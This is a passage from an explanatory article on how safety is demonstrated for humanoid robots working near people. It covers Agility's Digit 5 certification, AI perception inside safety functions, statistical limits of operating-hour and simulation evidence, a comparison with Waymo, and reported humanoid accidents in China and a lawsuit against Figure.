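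In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research institute, is still gathering information. On 23 November 2026, it published eight questions about humanoids at work, and it is accepting comments until 22 February 2027. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that NIOSH wants to know which hazards matter most, which design features should get priority and which tests would show how safe the robots are under realistic conditions. The notice proposes no new rules.

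### Digit 5: announced and certified

Agility Robotics wants to be among the first to let a humanoid work near people without a barrier. Its earlier robots show how a safety function can cause a new hazard. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication broke down. Later versions carry the controller on board and come to a controlled stop if they lose contact.

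Even so, Agility has kept every Digit at its customers' sites behind barriers in case it falls (Stacker, *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*).

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026. It is about 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, almost twice as much as the average humanoid, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). AI software detects people nearby, and the robot avoids them, stops or sits down. Lights and sounds warn people when it is about to move, and a separate safety controller can intervene without a connection to the cloud. Agility calls its goal *cooperative safety*, in which the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance. Digit's safety therefore depends much more on the separation formula than on the contact limits.

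| Part of the system | What the companies have announced | How far certification has come |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of people | AI software on an NVIDIA IGX Thor computer | inspection planned before an independent body certifies it |
| Safety controller | on board and independent of the main software | level d announced for functions of the earlier Digit, but no level given at the launch of Digit 5 |
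| Reaction | avoid, stop or sit | no failure rate published at the launch |
| Whole robot | work near people without barriers | the standard for such robots is still a draft |

Some reports make the robot sound further along than it is. The headline of Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) presents safe work alongside people as an existing capability, but the article describes it only as a design aim. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says of cooperative safety that "we have solved it". But MoveTheNeedle.news still described it as a development objective in November 2026, two months after the launch.

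NVIDIA (2026) announced that its inspection laboratory would examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before final certification by an outside body. The laboratory will use standards including IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which grades functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 2 covers the same failure rates as performance level d. The IGX Thor computer contains an isolated safety processor that NVIDIA describes as "SIL 3 capable". The processor can be part of a function with that rating, but functions running on the computer do not automatically have it. The outside certification matters because NVIDIA both supplies the computer and runs the laboratory.

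Early customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and Agility aims for general availability by the end of that year. If ISO 25785-1 takes its planned three years, customers will have the robot before the standard exists. Certifiers can still assess individual functions under existing standards, but they will have no agreed requirements for the robot's stability.

Sitting down is probably a better safe state than standing for such a heavy robot, because it lowers the centre of mass. If Digit 5 fell while standing, with its centre of mass at a height of 1 m, it would release almost 1,300 joules. But if the robot in the aisle needed another second to sit down after stopping, a person walking towards it would cover another 1.6 m. The distance without the allowance for reaching limbs would grow from 2.07 to 3.67 m, so the detector would have to recognise people 1.6 m farther away.

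### May AI perception carry a safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether software like Digit 5's person detector should be part of a safety function. Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that AI can make a warehouse more productive but should not be responsible for keeping its workers safe. On this view, safety should depend on a separate system that works regardless of what the AI does.

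NVIDIA, by contrast, argues in a technical article on Halos, its safety system for robots, that traditional safety methods suit orderly environments but don't work for robots outside cages. A laser scanner can't tell a person from a stack of boxes, so a robot that stops for every object may get little done.

NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors wrongly register the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. NVIDIA therefore adds cameras in the building and AI software that detects people. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the software detects nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection. The system switches the protection back on when someone enters the area.

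The system also checks for its own errors. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, such as images taken in dimmed light. Another program discards detections that arrive too late. The software that makes the final decision runs on the isolated safety processor, and if the monitor raises an alarm, the forklift's ordinary protection comes back on. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept, which is not the same as certifying a forklift in use.

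If the AI can only add stops to those of a conventional scanner, missing a person leaves people as well protected as before, but if it can switch the scanner off, a miss removes their protection. NVIDIA's forklift uses the riskier arrangement, although it returns to a conventional system when the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor does not help if the software misclassifies a well-lit person as part of the cargo.

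Digit 5 is closer to the riskier arrangement because AI detection partly replaces a physical barrier. A barrier also protects people from a robot that has lost its balance, which even perfect detection can't do on its own.

Using a conventional scanner instead is harder on a humanoid than on a forklift. A scanner 0.2 m above the floor has a clear view on a wheeled vehicle because the vehicle stays level. If a walking robot tilts the scanner forwards by 5°, the beams hit the floor 2.3 m ahead, which is less than the 3.19 m that the separation formula requires. The robot would then stop because the scanner detected the floor as an obstacle. Several scanners, or one that measures in three dimensions, could help, but software would still have to distinguish a person's feet from the floor.

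ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that a separate system keeps in check. It also classifies AI by whether engineers can assess it with existing safety methods, need additional ones or have no adequate methods. A neural network that decides whether a robot stops for a person falls under the most demanding kind of use, and existing methods alone are not enough to assess it. A successor with more detailed rules, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development.

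Agility, which is contributing to that successor, wants it to require manufacturers to measure how well the AI performs, including how well they can detect its failures, and to keep monitoring it after delivery in case conditions change. This seems more workable than a complete ban, since humanoids without a barrier need some way to find people. But the measurements have to show that the AI is as reliable as the safety function requires. For the robot that meets ten people an hour, showing by testing alone that it misses fewer than one person in ten million would take about 30 million independent encounters without a miss.

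## How much safety can tests and operating hours demonstrate?

A company can also count the accidents that complete robots have at work. This requires no model of the robot and no assumed limit on perception errors, because the count already includes the effects of real floors, sensors and people. But serious accidents are rare, so a record without any has to be very long before it is good evidence of safety.

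### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures people at a constant rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability of getting through n hours without an injury is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n hours without an injury, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

injury rate < 3/n per hour.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The first section's example of 3,000 encounters without a touch used the same rule, with encounters in place of hours.

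Agility's Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal, which gives no injury count. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate would be 3/65,000, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour, which is one injury every 21,700 hours.

Agility wants its next Digit to work more than 20 hours a day (Ticong, 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*). At 20 hours a day, one robot with this injury rate would hurt someone about once every three years. A fleet of 500, the number in the title of *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), would hurt someone about every two days. Digit's true rate may be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to show it.

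Those hours also come from robots behind barriers. A robot that fell over every day would injure nobody as long as people stayed on the other side, so the record is weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 will be without barriers. Agility could learn more from the same hours by counting falls, failed stops and people the detector missed. If Digit had fallen 13 times, Agility would know the fall rate to within a factor of about two, but would still have to estimate how often a fall would hit someone.

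The table shows how long a fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need to demonstrate a rate below one injury in a million hours. (Performance level d has the same upper limit, but it counts dangerous failures of one safety function rather than injuries.)

| Injuries during the count | Hours needed | Days for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 474 |
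| 3 | 7.8 million | 775 |

A robot ten times safer than required can still miss the 300-day target. At a true rate of one injury per ten million hours, the fleet would have a 26% chance of injuring someone during the first three million hours. At one injury per 100,000 hours, it would injure 30 people on average in that time, although the company would presumably stop the fleet sooner.

Operating hours therefore can't be the main evidence for letting a robot work without a barrier. Agility plans to deploy Digit 5 more widely after gathering operational and safety data from the first robots, according to Ticong. Ten robots working 20 hours a day for six months would collect 36,000 hours, enough to show only that the rate is below about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

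### Why an update or a new site weakens the count

The rule of three assumes a constant injury rate, but new software can change that rate. If Agility updated a fleet of 500 robots every 90 days, each version would collect 900,000 hours. If no injuries occurred, those hours would show a rate below 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. No version could demonstrate the target of 10⁻⁶ from its own hours, however long the fleet kept working.

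Engineers could carry over operating hours from earlier versions if they could show that an update does not make the robot more dangerous, which is harder than showing that it makes the robot better on average. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared an original and an improved controller for a four-legged Unitree Go2 in simulation. The improved controller cut the estimated failure rate by 59%. In 119,920 matched runs, many on deliberately difficult ground, it succeeded 681 times where the original had failed, but failed 335 times where the original had succeeded.

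An update also reaches every robot at about the same time. Five hundred robots accumulate operating hours quickly, but a fault in their shared software can make all of them dangerous on the same day.

Moving the same robot to a new site changes its operating conditions. The aisles may be darker or the floor smoother, and visitors may include children. Hours at one site are weak evidence of safety at another, so the number of sites matters too. If nine randomly chosen sites were all free of some hazard, up to 28% of similar sites could still have it (at 95% confidence). Agility's nine sites are probably not a random sample, since they belong to companies willing to try a humanoid early.

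If people are near the robot for two minutes of every hour at the old sites and 20 minutes at the new one, the injury rate could rise tenfold without any change in the robot. A count of encounters or hours near people would transfer better between sites than a count of operating hours.

### Simulated hours and deliberate searches

A simulator can supply hours much faster, and without endangering anyone. A computer running 4,096 simulated robots at normal speed would reach three million hours in about a month. The rule of three would then give a limit on the injury rate in the simulator. To apply that limit to a warehouse, engineers have to assume that the simulator reproduces every important cause of injury and that each occurs as often as in reality. If the simulator has no glass doors, for example, its injury rate leaves out injuries involving them, however long it runs.

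Engineers can also search for failures deliberately, a method called *falsification*. A program varies conditions such as an object's weight or position and concentrates on the cases most likely to cause a failure. The SPARK tests with added noise and delay were a simple form of this.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) describes a two-stage method for testing robots that pick up and place objects. The first stage spreads tests across all the conditions, and the second concentrates on the boundary between success and failure. This boundary is established only for the simulator until someone checks it on a real robot. Earlier research suggests that simulations often reveal the right causes of failure but give the wrong thresholds. The first stage also varies each condition independently, although larger boxes, for example, are usually heavier.

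A search for failures can show that a robot fails under certain conditions, which gives engineers something to fix. It doesn't show how often the robot will fail at work, because the search program is designed to pick hard cases. If the search finds no failures, either the robot has few or the search missed them.

### Sampling rare events

*Importance sampling* also concentrates on difficult cases, but it corrects for that concentration to estimate the failure rate. Suppose that a person steps out from behind a rack just in front of the robot in 1% of encounters. The robot fails in 1% of those encounters and never in the others, so its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. Engineers would expect only one failure in 10,000 ordinary runs, which is too few for a useful estimate.

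Now they have someone step out in half of the runs. They can expect about 50 failures in 10,000 runs. Such encounters are 50 times as frequent in the simulation as in the warehouse, so each failure counts as only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted total is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which again gives a rate of one in 10,000, but the random error is now about 14% instead of 100%.

The correction depends on the 1% figure. If people step out in 3% of encounters, the true failure rate is three times the estimate, and more simulated runs will not reveal the mistake. The estimate is also sensitive to unexpected failures. A single failure in one of the supposedly harmless encounters would count as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 failures and nearly triple the estimated rate.

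*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a finite number of runs. The guarantee has two probabilistic parts, which are how accurate the estimate is and how confident engineers can be that their random sample supports that accuracy. Neither part accounts for errors in the simulator.

In simulation, He and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often a Go2 robot failed on ground with bumps and hollows of up to 10 cm. Failures included falls, hard contacts, getting stuck and running out of time. They trained a neural network to predict which ground would cause a failure, then chose such ground more often. The original controller failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs under normal conditions. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in 120,000 runs, whereas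 the selected runs produced at least 681.

The researchers also tested a real arm that had to put a banana on a plate, with 50 trials weighted in the same way.

| Policy | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2% | 6.2% to 16.7% |
| Trained further on randomly chosen demonstrations | 18.1% | 9.4% to 28.3% |
| Trained further on high-risk demonstrations, with the original policy for low-risk scenes | 3.7% | 1.3% to 6.6% |

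The trials had very unequal weights. Their effective sample size was 12.4, so they were roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted trials. The confidence intervals also leave out any error in the risk network. That network selected the training data, the policy to use and the tests, so a danger it rated as low would have received little attention at all three stages. He and colleagues kept people away from the robot and write that their results do not certify safety where people are present.

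### Combining simulation with real trials

If engineers run some of the same trials in reality and in simulation, they can measure how wrong the simulator is. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. Its basic estimate is

real score ≈ average score in simulation + average of (real − simulated score) in the paired trials.

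For example, if the robot scores 0.80 in simulation, and the paired trials show that it scores 0.10 lower in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 0.70. The method then calculates a confidence interval that holds for a finite number of trials, even if the simulator is poor. It assumes engineers draw all the test conditions at random from the same source.

One test of combining real and simulated trials used a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy, which had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, had to do the same with the other objects. Each object got a score from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), averaged over five real attempts. With 60 objects and no simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.187 wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 0.16. Achieving this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more of them on average.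 The saving depends on how closely the simulator matches reality.

The table shows this dependence. A correlation of 1 means that real and simulated scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that simulated scores do not help predict how the real robot will do.

| Policy and test | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
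| General policy, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

The last two rows differ only in whether they include one difficult starting position. Without it, the remaining differences between trials were too subtle for the simulator to predict. Running more simulations does not solve this. Even in the second case, the benefit levelled off after about 5,000 simulated trials, because the 60 paired trials limited how well the researchers could measure the simulator's error.

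The same limit makes the method unsuitable for rare injuries. Suppose the simulator leaves out an accident that happens in one real trial in 1,000. Sixty paired trials have only a 6% chance of including it, so the correction would probably be zero.

Many robot studies lack even this statistical care. Badithela and colleagues note that most report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials. A robot that succeeds in all 20 trials could still fail up to 14% of the time (at 95% confidence). The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds similar gaps in large comparisons. RoboArena, for instance, ran thousands of trials at seven institutions but published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

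According to the review, a sequential test can often decide between two policies with a fraction of the usual trials, because researchers check the results as they come in and stop once the difference is clear. Stopping at a favourable moment makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic, so they need a *confidence sequence*, an interval that stays valid however often they check. A company's record of accident-free hours can be too optimistic for the same reason if the company chooses when to announce it.

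### Why the evidence for driverless cars is stronger

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

Waymo's cars differ from humanoids most obviously in how long they have operated. Fortune reports that they have driven 270 million miles, which at an assumed average speed of 20 miles an hour is 13.5 million hours, about 200 times Digit's total. The cars also drove among other people the whole time, whereas Digit worked behind barriers.

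Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on similar roads because crashes are common enough for researchers to estimate how often those drivers injure someone. It can then show that its cars do better without having to prove that injuries almost never happen. Humanoids have no such human baseline, since workplace statistics count injured warehouse workers but rarely record how often one worker knocked another over. A comparison would also have to account for the different tasks that people and robots do.

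Waymo carried out the analysis itself, but outsiders can partly check its account against a public record, because US rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the road safety regulator NHTSA. The result is an average over many software versions and places, so it doesn't show that the newest version is equally safe in a new city.

Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit puts humanoids about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems that collect failures and learn from them (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, 2026). iMerit has a commercial interest in such systems, but the difference in published evidence is certainly large.

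### What do we know about accidents with humanoids?

The public record for 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of short news reports about shows in China, plus one American lawsuit. It is almost certainly incomplete.

The kick in Urumqi in June 2026, described in the first section, shows that even a filmed accident may reveal little. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and reports that the boy was not seriously injured. The subheading attributes the view that the robot worked "as intended" to engineers, but the article quotes none.

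Accounts of who controlled the robot differ. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an Asia Business Daily article that cites Yonhap, describes shows with programmed movements and reports that the boy leaned in during a spinning kick. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that his parents allege staff were operating the robot and gave no help afterwards. Neither account mentions a system that would have stopped the kick when a child came close. If the robot was carrying out its programme, it could have hurt the boy without any part failing.

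Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons. That is less than half of the 220 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 permits for a brief impact on an adult's abdomen, yet the boy doubled over in pain. Nobody appears to have measured this kick, so Lim's figure may be too low. The adult limits may also be too high for a small child.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Gruendel claims that Figure dismissed him days after he warned its executives about safety risks. The complaint describes a robot that cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash into a steel refrigerator door "during a malfunction", according to VnExpress's *Engineer says he was fired*. A summary by the law firm DDG adds that the robot narrowly missed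 an employee, that impact tests measured forces far above those needed to fracture an adult skull, and that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses.

Figure denies these allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, according to the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. The published accounts don't give a cause for the alleged malfunction.

The table includes the other cases from the first section and two that Lim mentions briefly.

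| Case | What news reports or court papers establish | What remains alleged or disputed | Perception, control or remote operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science museum, Xiangyang, November 2025 | A robot kicked a girl in the face, and she lost four teeth | The museum says the operator misjudged the distance and gave a wrong command | Remote operation, if the museum is right |
| Figure, complaint filed in November 2025 | A former safety head is suing the company | A malfunctioning robot damaged a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee | Unknown |
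| Shopping centre, Chengdu, February 2026 | A robot and an elderly spectator collided | Whether the robot knocked the spectator down or the spectator ran into it | Unknown; the robot reportedly left its planned path |
| Festival, Shanxi, March 2026 | A dancing G1 injured a child with its arm (one report) | No competing account | Unknown |
| Show, Urumqi, June 2026 | A G1 kicked a boy in the stomach, on video | Whether the robot followed a programme or staff were steering it | Remote operation or a programme that ignored bystanders |
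| "Robot Olympics" in China, "last May" | A robot left its track and hit a spectator (one report) | No competing account | Unknown |

None of these reports cites a published technical investigation. The museum gave the clearest explanation, but it was also responsible for the show. A robot that leaves its path may have misjudged its own position (perception), failed to follow a correct command (control) or received a wrong command from an operator. Video alone is usually not enough to tell which of these happened.

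No one can calculate an injury rate from the table either, because nobody has published how many hours humanoids perform in public, and unfilmed accidents may never reach the news.

### What a reporting duty would add

There is no common duty to report incidents, so the public record depends on video footage, journalism and lawsuits. Incident databases organise this material but can't add information that nobody disclosed. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry on the Figure case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), is an AI-generated summary of the allegations and adds no independent evidence that the refrigerator incident happened.

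Official records can also lack detail. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a private accident register, describes how an industrial arm injured a worker in 2019 after they entered the machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door behind them. The entry relies on a single document from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and lists the location as not established. American employers must tell OSHA when a work accident puts an employee in hospital, but this duty does not cover a child injured at a robot show.

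For humanoids, a useful report would state the software version, whether a person was steering the robot, the robot's estimate of where people were, and what its safety functions did. Companies would also have to publish operating hours, ideally with hours near people listed separately, because injury reports alone would give the number of accidents but not the rate. NIOSH's request for information, described in the previous section, could help decide what to collect, but it does not require anyone to report.

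The duty would have to include near misses. A rule that covered only injuries would have left the alleged refrigerator incident unrecorded, because nobody was hurt.
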